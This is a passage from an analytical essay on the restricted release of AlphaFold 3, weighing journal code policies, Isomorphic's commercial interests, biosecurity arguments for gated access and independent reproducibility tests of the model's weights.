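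Other journals have changed more. *PLOS Biology*'s *Code Availability* policy requires authors submitting papers from 1 January 2026 to publish the code behind their results. *PLOS Medicine* introduced a code-sharing policy on 22 April 2026 (PLOS Medicine, *Code Sharing Guidance*, 2026). The *Science* journals found that many of their authors had not shared code that others needed, but their planned steps for 2026 mainly concern data, according to STM's *Driving data sharing at the Science family journals*.

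Google DeepMind would have had trouble publishing AlphaFold 3 in *PLOS Biology* under the new policy without releasing the code. The journal accepts legal, ethical, contractual and dual-use reasons for withholding code (dual use means that people could also use it to do harm), but not commercial interest. It may still reject a paper that has an accepted reason if the missing code is essential. A company might still qualify under the contractual exception if it has a suitable agreement with a subsidiary.

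PLOS Biology also doesn't let authors be the only people who handle requests for restricted code. A third party, such as an institutional committee, should distribute it. Google's application form for the AlphaFold 3 weights would not meet this rule, because Google alone decides who gets them. But it isn't clear that the rule would apply, because the journal lists "new computational models" among the things that authors must share without specifying whether that includes the weights.

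## The case for restricted release

Google DeepMind openly gave a commercial reason for withholding AlphaFold 3's code. According to Undark, Pushmeet Kohli told a *Nature* reporter that the company had to "strike a balance" between giving scientists access and "not compromising Isomorphic's ability to pursue commercial drug discovery".

Google presented the free server as a way for scientists to use the model regardless of their computing resources or expertise in machine learning. A defender could add that the restrictions protect a business whose income might pay for more research. *Nature*'s decision to accept the paper can also be defended on the grounds that companies may stop publishing in journals that require full release, and that experts can rebuild a model from detailed pseudocode. These four arguments are largely independent and don't all support the same restrictions.

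### The free server

Most biologists don't write software or own a data-centre graphics processor, so they would get little from a model's code and weights and much more from a website that runs it for them. Lindsay Willmore, a research engineer at Google DeepMind, compared AlphaFold Server to Google Maps in Google's *How we built AlphaFold 3 to predict the structure and interaction*. Users paste in their sequences, press a button and wait a few minutes.

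The server can handle fairly large problems, up to 5,000 tokens per job according to EMBL-EBI's training course. A token is one amino acid, one DNA or RNA letter, or one atom of a ligand, so a job can include ten proteins of 500 amino acids each. Google DeepMind has raised the daily quota from 10 jobs to 20 and then 30.

Even Roland Dunbrack, the reviewer who had asked for the code, accepted part of this argument. He told GEN that a cell biologist interested in a particular pair of proteins could enter a few jobs by hand and get a result. He was more worried about researchers who develop new methods, because they need to run a model thousands of times.

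Scientists made over a million predictions on the server in about its first two months. By November 2025 the total had passed 8 million, according to *AlphaFold*, a review of the project's first five years by Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues (2025). The review gives the number of users only as "thousands". If that means fewer than 10,000, the average user made more than 800 predictions, which seems too many for a cell biologist checking a few proteins. A small number of heavy users could have raised the average, though, and "thousands" may be a loose description.

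The free database of AlphaFold 2 predictions has had over 3 million users, by the same account. It also requires no programming or special hardware, and companies may use it. Google has therefore reached far more biologists by giving away predictions on open terms than by running a restricted server. A database couldn't have replaced the server, however, because nobody can compute in advance how every protein will bind to every possible drug.

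A server is worth offering, but it doesn't justify keeping the weights from people who can use them, since a company can offer both, as Google DeepMind has done for academics since November 2024. It also doesn't explain why the server's users couldn't enter their own ligands. Computing costs could justify a daily quota, but EMBL-EBI's course attributes the server's limitations to licence terms.

### *Nature*'s editorial

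*Nature*'s editors answered their critics in an editorial on 22 May 2024, two weeks after publishing the paper. They called the decision to publish without code an "opportunity for conversation" and pointed out that private funders pay for most of the world's research, much of which never appears in a peer-reviewed journal. GEN reported that the editors therefore argued that journals should work with company scientists so that these scientists can submit their research. According to MR Online, the editors also asked readers for ideas on how to promote open science.

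The editors also defended their right under the journal's policy to make exceptions. Magdalena Skipper, the editor-in-chief, told Retraction Watch that they weigh many factors, including biosecurity, and that the policy's purpose is to make materials available "upon reasonable request".

This discretion has an advantage. If a journal has a fixed rule and a company refuses to follow it, the editors can only reject the paper. If they can make exceptions, they can ask for something in return, such as a full description of the method.

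Isomorphic's two big announcements suggest how much scientists can gain when a company publishes in a journal. Isomorphic and Google DeepMind published AlphaFold 3 in *Nature* with pseudocode and a long supplement. Scientists learned much less from the IsoDDE report, which Isomorphic published by itself with "little methodological detail", according to Clinical Laboratory International. The comparison is imperfect because Google DeepMind has a stronger tradition of publishing than Isomorphic, and Isomorphic may have had more to lose from disclosing its methods by 2026.

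The editors argued less convincingly that publishing companies' papers promotes "verification of the research". Dunbrack, who reviewed the AlphaFold 3 paper, couldn't verify its results without the program.

James Fraser, who co-wrote the open letter, told GEN that many companies want the journal's "stamp" of approval. If he is right, the editors had the leverage to insist on more than pseudocode.

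A journal could publish a company's paper on a restricted model with a notice that reviewers had not been able to run the program, and explain why it had made an exception. This would keep most of the benefit of publication, because readers would still get the method, the pseudocode and the company's results. The company would get less credit for claims that nobody had checked.

### Pseudocode as a substitute for code

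Skipper gave pseudocode as an example of an alternative that supports reproducibility. This argument is stronger than it first sounds for AlphaFold 3, because the supplement describes the method in detail, the training data is public, and Google's terms don't stop anyone from using both to build a similar model. Google DeepMind therefore shared the scientific idea and kept the product of its own engineering and computing.

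A patent is a similar bargain, in which an inventor discloses how something works in return for a temporary monopoly. Google's arrangement is more generous in letting rivals rebuild AlphaFold 3 immediately, but its restrictions on the weights, unlike a patent, have no end date.

Rebuilding a model takes a lot of work, as noted in the open letter, and the copy may not match the original. An earlier example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program. DeepMind never released its code, so enthusiasts rebuilt it from the published description and called their version Leela Chess Zero. In the comments under Retraction Watch's story, one reader considered the copy clearly weaker, but another replied that it had probably overtaken AlphaZero years ago.

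Both views could be right at different times. A good description can be enough for people with the time and computing power to rebuild the model, but it doesn't help someone who needs a working model now.

In May 2024, most academic chemists with new molecules to test still couldn't use AlphaFold 3 on them, because the server didn't accept those molecules and few chemistry groups could have built their own version from the pseudocode.

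The pseudocode argument also undermines the commercial one. If experts can rebuild the model from the paper, Isomorphic's competitors can hire experts to do it, and withholding the weights protects the company only until somebody succeeds. If rebuilding the model is too hard for competitors, it is also too hard for most academics, and pseudocode is a poor substitute for the program.

### Isomorphic's deals and fundraising

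AlphaFold 3 gave Isomorphic a large lead when it came out. In the companies' own tests, reported in *Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs reveal AI able to predict large swathes of biology* (Kahn, 2024), the model correctly predicted 76% of interactions between proteins and small molecules, against 52% for the best earlier software. A company that hopes to make money from drugs has an obvious reason not to share such a model with other drug developers.

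Isomorphic earns money by designing drugs, both for partners and for itself. It announced its first two big partnerships in January 2024, four months before the AlphaFold 3 paper:

- **Eli Lilly** agreed to pay $45 million upfront.
- **Novartis** agreed to pay $37.5 million upfront and to cover some research costs, for work on three undisclosed targets. It may also pay up to $1.2 billion in milestones, which are payments for reaching agreed stages of the work, and then royalties on sales. Goodwin's *Isomorphic Labs Announces Strategic Multi-Target Research Collaboration with Novartis* (2024) gives these terms. Goodwin is a law firm that advised Isomorphic on the deal.

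Isomorphic Labs (2024) valued the two partnerships at nearly $3 billion before royalties. The guaranteed upfront payments come to $82.5 million, or about 3% of that. The company will receive most of the rest only if its drug programmes succeed, and most drug programmes fail. It has since added Johnson & Johnson as a partner, but its May 2026 funding announcement doesn't include the deal's value.

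Investors have provided far more than these upfront payments. Isomorphic raised $600 million in 2025 in a round led by the investment firm Thrive Capital, according to PharmaCompass' database entry *Isomorphic Labs*. In May 2026 Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced another $2.1 billion, in a round also led by Thrive. The other investors included Alphabet, the Singaporean state investor Temasek and the UK Sovereign AI Fund.

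These facts give Kohli's argument some support. Lilly would have less reason to pay Isomorphic if its own chemists could run Isomorphic's best model, and investors would have less reason to back a company without an advantage over its rivals.

Isomorphic's partners are paying for drug candidates, and producing them takes more than a structure model. Google said in May 2024 that Isomorphic was using AlphaFold 3 together with other in-house models. Derek Lowe, a medicinal chemist who writes a well-known drug discovery blog, warned that month that a better structure doesn't tell a chemist whether a drug will be toxic or whether the liver will break it down. Releasing AlphaFold 3 to companies would have given away only part of Isomorphic's advantage.

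Isomorphic's fundraising supports the same conclusion. By the 2025 round, any company could already use Boltz-1, an openly licensed model of the same type as AlphaFold 3, and investors still gave Isomorphic $600 million. The 2026 round is harder to interpret, because Isomorphic had just announced a newer model, IsoDDE, and promised investors "proprietary AI and data at the core" of its work. Investors may well have been paying for a model that nobody else could copy.

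### Whether commercial income paid for AlphaFold

Drug revenue did not pay for AlphaFold 2 and paid for little of AlphaFold 3. Isomorphic was founded in 2021, after AlphaFold 2 had won its contest, and the upfront payments from Lilly and Novartis came too late to fund much of AlphaFold 3. Google's other businesses covered the costs. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) credits Google's large cash flow with letting DeepMind's scientists do exploratory research without worrying as much about revenue.

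A better version of the argument is that giving one model away may endanger funding for the next. Google's executives can stop paying for science that earns nothing, and there are signs that their patience is limited. Demis Hassabis's decision to give AlphaFold away reportedly caused tension inside the company. Reuters' *Exclusive-Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* reports that Google has gradually reduced DeepMind's independence since buying it in 2014, partly to make more money from its AI, and that in August 2026 staff learned that some teams were moving out of DeepMind and into the parent company.

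A research leader in that position might reasonably restrict one model to protect the budget for the next, but there is little evidence that this works. Google DeepMind dissolved the AlphaFold team despite restricting AlphaFold 3, and no public account shows how much the restrictions contributed to anyone's budget.

### Non-commercial terms, a delay or paid licences

Even if Isomorphic's income deserves protection, Google DeepMind could have protected it in at least three ways, and it chose the one that excludes the most people for the longest time.

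Non-commercial terms exclude every company, including many that will never compete with Isomorphic. Plant breeders and firms that develop enzymes for washing powder are not allowed to use AlphaFold 3, though excluding them brings Isomorphic no obvious income. The best defence of this broad rule is its simplicity. Google doesn't have to decide which companies count as competitors, or worry that an enzyme firm will later start a drug programme or sell itself to a company that has one.

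A time-limited delay would protect Isomorphic's head start and then let everyone use the model. This suits a field in which models are quickly superseded. Isomorphic announced IsoDDE 21 months after the AlphaFold 3 paper and reported that it was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the hardest cases. After that, Isomorphic had much less to lose by letting other companies use the old model. DeepMind did this with AlphaFold 2, eventually opening the weights to companies. With AlphaFold 3, academics had to wait six months, and companies are still waiting, with no date set.

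Paid commercial licences would bring in money from companies that now have no access to the model. *DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 enhances 3D biomolecular modeling*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, said at the time that Isomorphic would control commercial access. Isomorphic could have built a licensing business, but its deals with Lilly and Novartis are for drug discovery.

The Novartis terms suggest why Isomorphic might prefer it that way. The maximum milestone payments average $400 million per target, and a software licence is unlikely to cost nearly as much. A big drug company with its own copy of the model might also decide it didn't need Isomorphic as a partner. This reasoning doesn't apply to the enzyme firm or the plant breeder, which were never going to sign a drug deal. Selling them a licence would bring in extra income at little risk, though Google would have to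 restrict what they could use the model for. Small start-ups might not be able to afford a licence.

The commercial argument is therefore a fairly good reason to delay release to drug companies and to charge companies in other industries for licences. It is a much weaker reason for a ban on all commercial use that is still in force more than two years later. The pseudocode is another reason to limit the restriction to a delay, because withholding the original model achieves little once competitors have rebuilt it from the published method.

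### IsoDDE and the missing method

Isomorphic avoided rebuilds of IsoDDE by withholding the method as well as the model. Several groups had used the AlphaFold 3 paper to build openly licensed competitors, so the company knew a detailed supplement could help others do the same. It hasn't publicly given this as its reason for withholding the method. Max Jaderberg, its president, said he hoped the report would "galvanize" other teams, according to Scientific American.

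That hope has some basis, because other developers now know that much better predictions are possible, which helps them decide whether to keep trying. Gabriele Corso, who co-developed Boltz-2, called the results "a new baseline to match — but also to pass".

Confidentiality agreements could also stop Isomorphic from publishing any data it licenses from others. They would be a weaker excuse for not describing the model's design, which is Isomorphic's own work.

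The main objection is that a report like this earns scientific credit without scientific scrutiny. It is titled like a journal article, and anyone can cite it through a DOI, the permanent identifier that journals also use. Isomorphic Labs ran the tests itself and chose which results to include, describing the report in its launch announcement as a preview of "a subset" of the system's capabilities. *Nature*'s news team covered the results, with praise from independent scientists. Three months later, the company mentioned the published results when it announced $2.1 billion in funding.

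Isomorphic can reasonably reply that the open letter about AlphaFold 3 said the paper's level of disclosure would have been fine for a company website, and that this time the company didn't ask a journal to certify anything. People who signed that letter can't easily complain that Isomorphic then stayed away from journals. Their criticism applies better to anyone who treats the reported scores as established facts.

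Isomorphic could also let others test IsoDDE without revealing how it works. It could enter a blind contest like CASP, which needs only the system's predictions. Competitors would then find out how good the system is.

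## The biosecurity case for restricting access

A developer might also restrict a biological model because somebody could use it to do harm. This is a biosecurity argument, where biosecurity means protection against serious biological dangers, whether natural, accidental or deliberate. It is separate from the commercial argument and would apply to a charity's model as much as to Google's.

### From dangerous models to gated weights

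The case for restricting access starts from the claim that some biological models could help a person cause serious harm. Analysts at Harvard's Belfer Center expect the nearer danger to come from AI that makes up for an inexperienced person's lack of training, and the gravest long-term danger to come from AI that helps people design pathogens. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* also warns that some specialised tools could "make more deadly attacks possible", as well as put existing methods within reach of more people.

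The biosecurity case for restricting access is plausible for a minority of models. Researchers at RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, two policy institutes, rated 57 of the most advanced biological AI tools, according to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*. They marked 13 red, for high concern, and 15 amber, for tools that need a closer look. About half got neither label. These ratings describe what a tool might make possible, not harm it has caused. In May 2024, Google DeepMind's staff knew of no credible report that anyone had used, or tried to use, a biological design model as a weapon.

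Releasing weights is also irreversible. Carter and Butchello (2026) point out in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* that once a developer has shared a whole model, some version of it will probably always be available. The developer can therefore do little about a danger discovered after the release, whereas one who was too cautious can still publish the weights later.

Gated access lets a developer check who applicants are, refuse some and forbid the others to share the weights. A developer that offers the model through an API has more control, because it can also watch for unusual requests. If this is right, developers should gate the riskiest models.

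That conclusion covers only the riskiest models, so someone has to identify them. Regulators have used the amount of computing that went into training as a rough guide to the risk of chatbots, but GovAI doubts that it works as well for biological models, so someone has to assess those by what they can do.

### What *Nature* and Google DeepMind said about AlphaFold 3

*Nature*'s editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, mentioned biosecurity to Retraction Watch while describing how the journal makes decisions about missing code in general. She did not say that the AlphaFold 3 paper had raised a biosecurity concern.

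Google DeepMind published its own view on the day the AlphaFold 3 paper came out. *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3* (Griffin, Howard and colleagues, 2024) said that the model "can be safely released" and didn't materially increase risk compared with other easily available structure predictors.

They described how the company had reached this view. Over the whole AlphaFold project, it had consulted more than 50 experts in fields from DNA synthesis and virology to national security. One of its teams wrote an ethics and safety assessment with the AlphaFold researchers and outside experts, and an internal council reviewed it. The company also compared the model with what was already public, including the Protein Data Bank, which contains structures from viruses and other pathogens. According to Fortune (2024), John Jumper likewise discussed the consultation with reporters in terms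 of marginal risk, the danger that a model adds to what people can already do without it.

The company reasoned in part that AlphaFold 3 predicts structures and does not design new molecules. This distinction is useful but not sharp, because people who design molecules use structure predictors to check their work. Other groups make roughly the same distinction. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading AI companies, focuses mainly on tools that contribute to design and engineering, especially when AI agents operate them, and less on tools that only classify or interpret biological data.

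Bryce Johnson complained in Undark that DeepMind had never named biosecurity as its reason for limiting access. He found only one relevant statement, a line in the press release about the 50 experts. The longer document supports his complaint more than he realized, because in it DeepMind called the model safe to release.

The company had based its judgement largely on what the model could predict compared with other tools, which doesn't depend on whose computer runs it. So the judgement largely applies to the weights too, even if "released" meant only the server in May 2024, as someone defending a biosecurity motive could argue. The company gave academics the weights six months later.

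Google DeepMind took one precaution on the server, blocking a small number of viral protein sequences. Griffin and colleagues called this a trial that might help with screening for future, more powerful models. The block applied to every user, whatever their employer.

### Whether the terms serve biosecurity

Under Google's terms, access to the AlphaFold 3 weights depends on the applicant's employer, which is a poor guide to whether the applicant is dangerous. A vaccine manufacturer with its own biosafety officers cannot get the weights, but a scientist at a small non-profit can. A biosecurity reviewer would care more about the applicant's identity and, for a very dangerous model, the planned project.

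Some of the terms would still be useful for security. Google learns the applicant's name and organisation, forbids recipients to share the weights with outsiders and can trace a leaked copy. It could keep all these safeguards and still give companies access, so biosecurity does not explain why it excludes them.

DeepMind did cite safety when it withheld parts of another model, AlphaMissense, from academics as well as companies. Johnson notes, citing *MIT Technology Review*, that DeepMind's responsible AI team and an outside biosafety expert assessed that decision. By contrast, DeepMind gave academics everything they needed to run AlphaFold 3 and kept only companies out, as one would expect if the reason was commercial.

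### Evo 2 and the missing viruses

The Arc Institute dealt with the same problem by restricting what its DNA model, Evo 2, could learn. The training data included 9.3 trillion letters of DNA from all the main branches of life, but left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals and plants. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues described the model in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* and released the weights, code and training data to everyone in February 2025.

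Arc Institute then tested whether leaving these viruses out of the training data had worked. Evo 2 was bad at predicting their DNA. For proteins from viruses that infect humans, its scores did not correlate with how well mutated versions worked in experiments. Arc also had people probe the model for dangerous outputs. When they tried to get proteins from harmful viruses, the results were "effectively random", according to Arc Institute's *Evo 2* (2026).

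The model remained useful for other work. Arc's researchers used it to help design phages, viruses that infect only bacteria and might one day treat antibiotic-resistant infections. Of the 285 designs they tested, 16 worked. Other scientists have applied Evo 2 to Alzheimer's disease and the genetics of farm animals, and users have downloaded it from Hugging Face more than 100,000 times.

Virologists, including those who work on vaccines, are the most affected because they get a model that performs badly on their subject. EvolutionaryScale accepted a similar drawback when it removed viral proteins from the training data of ESM-3 Open. It also gave that model a non-commercial licence, so the release combined a safety measure with a commercial restriction.

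Filtering a model's pretraining data reduces the risk of an open release but does not eliminate it. The UK's AI Security Institute tested this approach on open protein models, and its *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) calls the filtering effective and selective but "not necessarily durable".

Evo 2 shows that a developer can publish an ambitious biological model in full and still take biosecurity seriously. *Nature* published the Evo 2 paper in March 2026, less than two years after its editor-in-chief listed biosecurity among the reasons a paper's code might not be open.

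### How many models have safeguards

Few developers of biological AI models build in safeguards. In an earlier survey, Epoch AI's *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, fewer than 3% of biological models had any, although the most capable ones, such as ESM3 and AlphaFold 3, tended to have more. A newer survey, Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, covers 1,196 models released since September 2024 and found safeguards in 3.2% of them. More than half of the models with safeguards were general-purpose chatbots from the leading AI companies. Among all the other models, only 1.4%, or about 16, had safeguards. Only 2.5% of the whole set had a documented risk assessment before release.

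These percentages are less alarming than they sound, because many biological models do harmless jobs and need no safeguards. A low average is therefore weak evidence about the dangerous ones. The number of tools with safeguards among the 13 that RAND marked red would be more useful, but RAND's summary doesn't include it.

The count may also have errors in both directions. Epoch AI used language models to extract the information from papers. Its staff checked every safeguard the models found, but not every paper where they found none, so the count may miss some. It could also include restrictions imposed for commercial reasons, because Epoch AI counts restrictions on access as safeguards.

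The survey is better evidence about common practice in the field. Most models come from universities, and developers rarely assess the risks before they publish. A few scientists may therefore be releasing dangerous models without having considered the risks.

### Proposals for managed access

Carter and Butchello wrote their framework for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that also works on biological threats. The framework is meant to help such developers decide. It proposes four levels of risk, with stricter checks at each higher level and looser checks for people who only use an API. The examples in the table are theirs.

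| Risk level | Example | Who may have the full model | Who may use an API |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very low | A model that predicts whether a protein will interact with other proteins or small molecules | Everyone | Everyone |
| Low | A general model of proteins or genomes without laboratory validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Everyone |
| Medium | A model that designs versions of one virus used in gene therapy | Legitimate users with a reason to need it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
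| High | A model trained on high-risk pathogens and validated with new laboratory data | Legitimate users with a specific project that requires it | Legitimate users with a reason to need it |

Commercial and non-commercial users can equally count as legitimate. At the low level, a developer would check a user's email address and affiliation with an organisation that has good reason to use such tools. At higher levels, it might look at the person's publications or whether their company has a relevant mission.

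AlphaFold 3 closely resembles the example of a very low-risk model, which anyone may download. A cautious assessor might put it one level higher, because Carter and Butchello consider a model riskier if it works across many kinds of organism. Even at that level, a drug company's scientists could get the weights after a simple check.

Evo 2 looks more like the low-risk example, but researchers have since validated some of its designs in the laboratory, which counts towards a higher level. Arc could argue that leaving out the viruses makes up for this. If that argument fails, Arc should have given the weights only to people it could identify. Developers who followed the framework would probably have loosened AlphaFold 3's terms and tightened Evo 2's.

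The main practical difficulty is checking users. A university laboratory with high staff turnover may struggle to keep even a simple registration system running for years. Checks on affiliation also favour scientists at rich, established institutions over those at new or poorly funded ones, particularly in the Global South. Carter and Butchello therefore want funders to pay for shared platforms that would host models and screen users. Jaime Yassif of the NTI has said that the organisation will work with partners on a demonstration platform.

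Some organisations already screen users without excluding businesses. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) says that the model, built for biology and drug discovery, became available to eligible organisations worldwide in September 2026. The company has published prices, so it presumably expects businesses to apply. CEPI, an international body that funds vaccines against epidemics, plans risk-based access tiers for its collection of data and AI tools, whose intended users include vaccine manufacturers.

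A restriction could also be temporary. Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings (2026), in *The time window before biological AI spreads*, propose an "embargo window" between the discovery of a dangerous capability and the model's wider release. During that time, selected outsiders would test the model and strengthen defences, for example by updating the systems that screen orders for synthetic DNA. The developer would say in advance what had triggered the embargo and what would end it. Without such conditions, they warn, a pause can become a "moat" that protects the developer's business. Google has set neither a biosecurity trigger nor an end date for its restrictions on AlphaFold 3.

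### Controls on data

Another proposal would leave most models unrestricted and control a small amount of their potential training data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels. The lowest covers the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions. The higher levels cover data from which a model could learn what makes a virus dangerous. Approved scientists could analyse the most sensitive data only inside a secure computing system, and results would have to pass a check before leaving it.

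An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules, which would apply to both companies and government-funded scientists. Researchers would get decisions by a guaranteed deadline and could appeal. The restrictions would lapse for any pathogen that was causing a serious outbreak, because scientists then need to share data quickly.

This plan should appeal to supporters of open models, because developers have less reason to worry about publishing weights if the most dangerous data is secure. The general idea has fairly broad support. More than 100 researchers endorsed data controls after a conference that marked 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on the safety of genetic engineering.

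The proposal's weakness is that it covers only new data, so anything already public stays public. It also depends on the assumption that a model needs the restricted data to become dangerous. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that they would have to revise the levels if models could learn the same things from ordinary sequences. A country that didn't join could also undo much of the benefit by publishing its own data.

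### Open rebuilds and future models

Several groups have built openly licensed models similar to AlphaFold 3, and a person with bad intentions could download one of them. Any protection Google's access restrictions offered in 2024 is therefore much weaker now. Google DeepMind judged the model against the tools already available, and those have since improved, so the company's own method leads to the same conclusion.

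However, if every developer compares a new model only with the latest open one, each release can look harmless while the total risk keeps growing. Assessors should also compare each new model with what people could do before any of these models existed.

Supporters of gating can reply that they are mainly worried about future models, and that AlphaFold 3 is a bad test of their argument. This is fair, because AlphaFold 3 is fairly safe and others can copy it, so gating it shows little about the effect of gating a dangerous model that others can't copy.

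How easily others can copy a model depends largely on its data. AlphaFold 3's published method and public training data made it unusually easy to imitate. A model trained on a laboratory's unpublished experiments would be much harder to rebuild, and Carter and Butchello also consider such data a reason to rate a model as riskier. Restricting access is therefore likely to remain effective longest for some of the models that most need it, but it would only delay the copying of a dangerous model built from public data.

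## What outsiders can check at each level of access

In the AlphaFold 3 paper, Abramson and colleagues claimed that their model clearly beat strong specialised programs in all but one category of structure prediction. Other scientists have tested this claim using what Google DeepMind had released at the time. They had the paper and the server at first, and later the inference code and weights, but never the training code.

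### The paper alone

A reader with only the paper can look for mistakes in the method or try to rebuild the model. Engineers at the start-up Ligo Biosciences did both in 2024. In the notes to Ligo's *AlphaFold3 Open-Source Implementation*, they reported three places where the pseudocode looked wrong.

Part of AlphaFold 3 processes an alignment of related protein sequences in several rounds. Each round also updates a table about pairs of amino acids, which the rest of the model uses. In the pseudocode, each round updates the table before it processes the alignment, so processing the alignment in the last round has no effect. AlphaFold 2 processed the alignment first, and Ligo went back to that order.

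Another was the formula for the training loss, the error score that training tries to reduce. AlphaFold 3 takes this part of its method from work on image generation by Karras and colleagues, who multiply each error by (*t*² + *s*²) / (*t* × *s*)². Here *t* is the amount of noise in the training example and *s* is a constant, 16 in AlphaFold 3. The AlphaFold 3 supplement has *t* + *s* in place of *t* × *s*, which Ligo took for a typing error. In Ligo's measurements, the printed version made the loss 100 to 1,000 times too large at the start of training. Once *t* passed 16, it also gave more weight to noisier examples, whereas the original method gives them less.

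The pseudocode also left out the shortcuts that add a layer's input to its output in the part that positions the atoms. Networks of this type usually have these shortcuts, which help them learn. Ligo's model learned much faster with them, though its engineers were less sure about this point than about the others.

Google DeepMind's inference code later let readers check the order of the steps and the shortcuts, because both affect every prediction. They can't use it to check the loss formula, which matters only in training. AlQuraishi's group at Columbia studied the code closely while building OpenFold3, according to Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions*.

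Ligo found probable errors in the paper's description of the model but couldn't tell whether the reported accuracy figures were right. Ligo's first release handled only single protein chains, which AlphaFold 2 could already predict.

The AlphaFold 2 paper had gaps too. *OpenFold* (Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues, 2024) describes how AlQuraishi's group rebuilt the model. The group started from the same sequence database as DeepMind but got 270,262 alignments for one part of the training data, while DeepMind had reported 355,993. The group suspects it misread an ambiguous description of a filter.

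Some developers who publish only a report, as Isomorphic did with IsoDDE, include scores from public benchmarks they ran themselves. In *We Still Haven’t Found What We’re Looking For*, the chemist Pat Walters welcomed such scores for PEARL, a model from the drug-discovery company Genesis, but regretted that Genesis had not disclosed the source of its synthetic training data. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell how many test cases resembled PEARL's training data.

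### A server or API

In 2024, AlphaFold Server's fixed list of ligands kept scientists from checking the AlphaFold 3 paper's results on new drugs, but they could still study proteins without ligands. In *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization* (August 2024), Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues examined proteins that switch between two shapes and attributed AlphaFold's predictions of the switched shapes to memorization of training structures.

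Hitawala and Gray tested AlphaFold 3 on antibodies the same year. It docked 8.9% of antibodies and 13.4% of nanobodies (smaller relatives of antibodies) onto their targets with high accuracy, according to Tamarind Bio's *Immune Proteins*.

Quotas make antibody predictions particularly hard to test on a server, because the score depends on the number of attempts. Each attempt uses a seed, a number that fixes the program's random choices. EMBL-EBI's *What AlphaFold 3 struggles with* explains that the best-ranked antibody predictions keep improving even at 1,000 seeds. If each job uses one seed, running 1,000 seeds for one antibody would have taken 100 days under the original quota of ten jobs a day, and would take 34 days at 30 a day. A poor score after a few seeds may therefore be due to the quota as well as the model.

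A server's owner can also change the model, the databases it searches or the chips it runs on, and users may not notice. People who have downloaded the weights can at least show which model they used by reporting the file's hash, a short code calculated from its contents that changes if they do, as Pazienza (2026) did in *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction*. Server users can't do this because they don't have the file.

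Reruns of old server jobs are hard to interpret. If a scientist gets a different structure, Google may have changed the model or moved the job to another type of chip. Pazienza found that changing the chip alone often changes which structure AlphaFold 3 returns, though usually only slightly. Large shifts in the predicted structures of many proteins would point to a new model or database, but the scientist could detect them only with a collection of old predictions and enough quota to repeat them.

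When a model is available only through an API, as AlphaGenome 2 is, its developer decides how long users can access older versions. Once Google retires a version, nobody outside the company can rerun the analyses in papers that used it.

### Rerunning AlphaFold 3 from its weights

Two laboratories may get different answers even with the same weights, input and seed. Pazienza, of LUISS university in Rome, ran AlphaFold 3 on 60 proteins with ligands, using two generations of Google's TPU chips and an Nvidia L4 graphics processor, with five seeds for each. For every seed, AlphaFold 3 produces five candidate structures and ranks them by its own confidence. Pazienza counted how often a change of chip put a different candidate first.

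He compared this with recompiling (translating the program again into instructions for the same chip) and with choosing a new seed. He also counted how often the top candidate switched between correct and incorrect. A correct prediction had to place the ligand within 2 ångströms (Å) of its experimental position, where 1 Å is a ten-billionth of a metre, and pass checks for physical plausibility.

| Change | Different candidate ranked first | Switched between correct and incorrect |
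| --- | --- | --- |
| Recompiling on either TPU | 0% | 0% |
| Recompiling on the L4 | 7.3% | 1.7% |
| Older TPU to newer TPU | 18.0% | 3.7% |
| Newer TPU to L4 | 20.7% | 3.3% |
| New seed on the newer TPU | Not comparable | 9.7% |

Different chips add numbers in different orders, so their rounding errors differ. AlphaFold 3's two best candidates often have almost the same score, and a tiny error can swap their ranking. When the top candidate changed, the ligand typically moved by less than 0.2 Å, about an eighth of the length of a carbon–carbon bond, so the difference hardly matters for most users.

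Variation between platforms matters more for people who compare models. With five seeds, AlphaFold 3's success rate differed by up to 6.7 percentage points between platforms, and simply recompiling on the L4 changed it by 5 points. On another 72 proteins, changing platform changed the rate by at most 1.4 points. A lead of two or three points in a small benchmark is therefore weak evidence that one model is better.

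Pazienza also reduced the disagreement between processors by making the main part of the network calculate with more precise numbers. Any two of five processors then agreed on the top candidate in at least 98% of predictions, though the runs took about 50% longer. He could make this change because he could edit the code.

He repeated the comparison on the A100 and H100, the two processors that Google DeepMind officially supports, and the top-ranked candidate differed between them in 20.7% of predictions. The company had verified the model's accuracy on both, but it doesn't warn users in its documentation that the top-ranked candidate can differ.

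Nobody outside the company can exactly rerun the paper's PoseBusters test, because academics receive only one weights file, and it doesn't include the version with the earlier training cut-off. Pazienza took his 60 complexes from PoseBusters, and 21 of them came out before the released model's cut-off, so it may have been trained on them. Running PoseBusters with the released weights is an easier test than the paper's.

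Published scores for other models can't always be reproduced either. *Calpha* (2026) reran several protein models from their released weights before using them for comparison. For DPLM-2, the average error in atomic positions was close to the published figure (7.59 Å against 7.7 Å), but the score for overall shape was clearly lower (0.71 against 0.79). The rerun doesn't show which score is right, but the discrepancy would not have been found without the weights.

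### Testing AlphaFold 3 on new cases

By early February 2025, less than three months after academics got the weights for AlphaFold 3, two groups at the University of Basel had posted results from independent tests of the model with ligands. Both groups wanted to know whether it had learned how drugs bind to proteins or had mostly memorized similar examples.

#### Runs N' Poses

Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, explain how they built Runs N' Poses, the benchmark Isomorphic used for IsoDDE. It contains 2,600 protein–ligand complexes that became public after September 2021. They ran AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Protenix and Boltz-1 on it, generating 25 structures per complex with each model.

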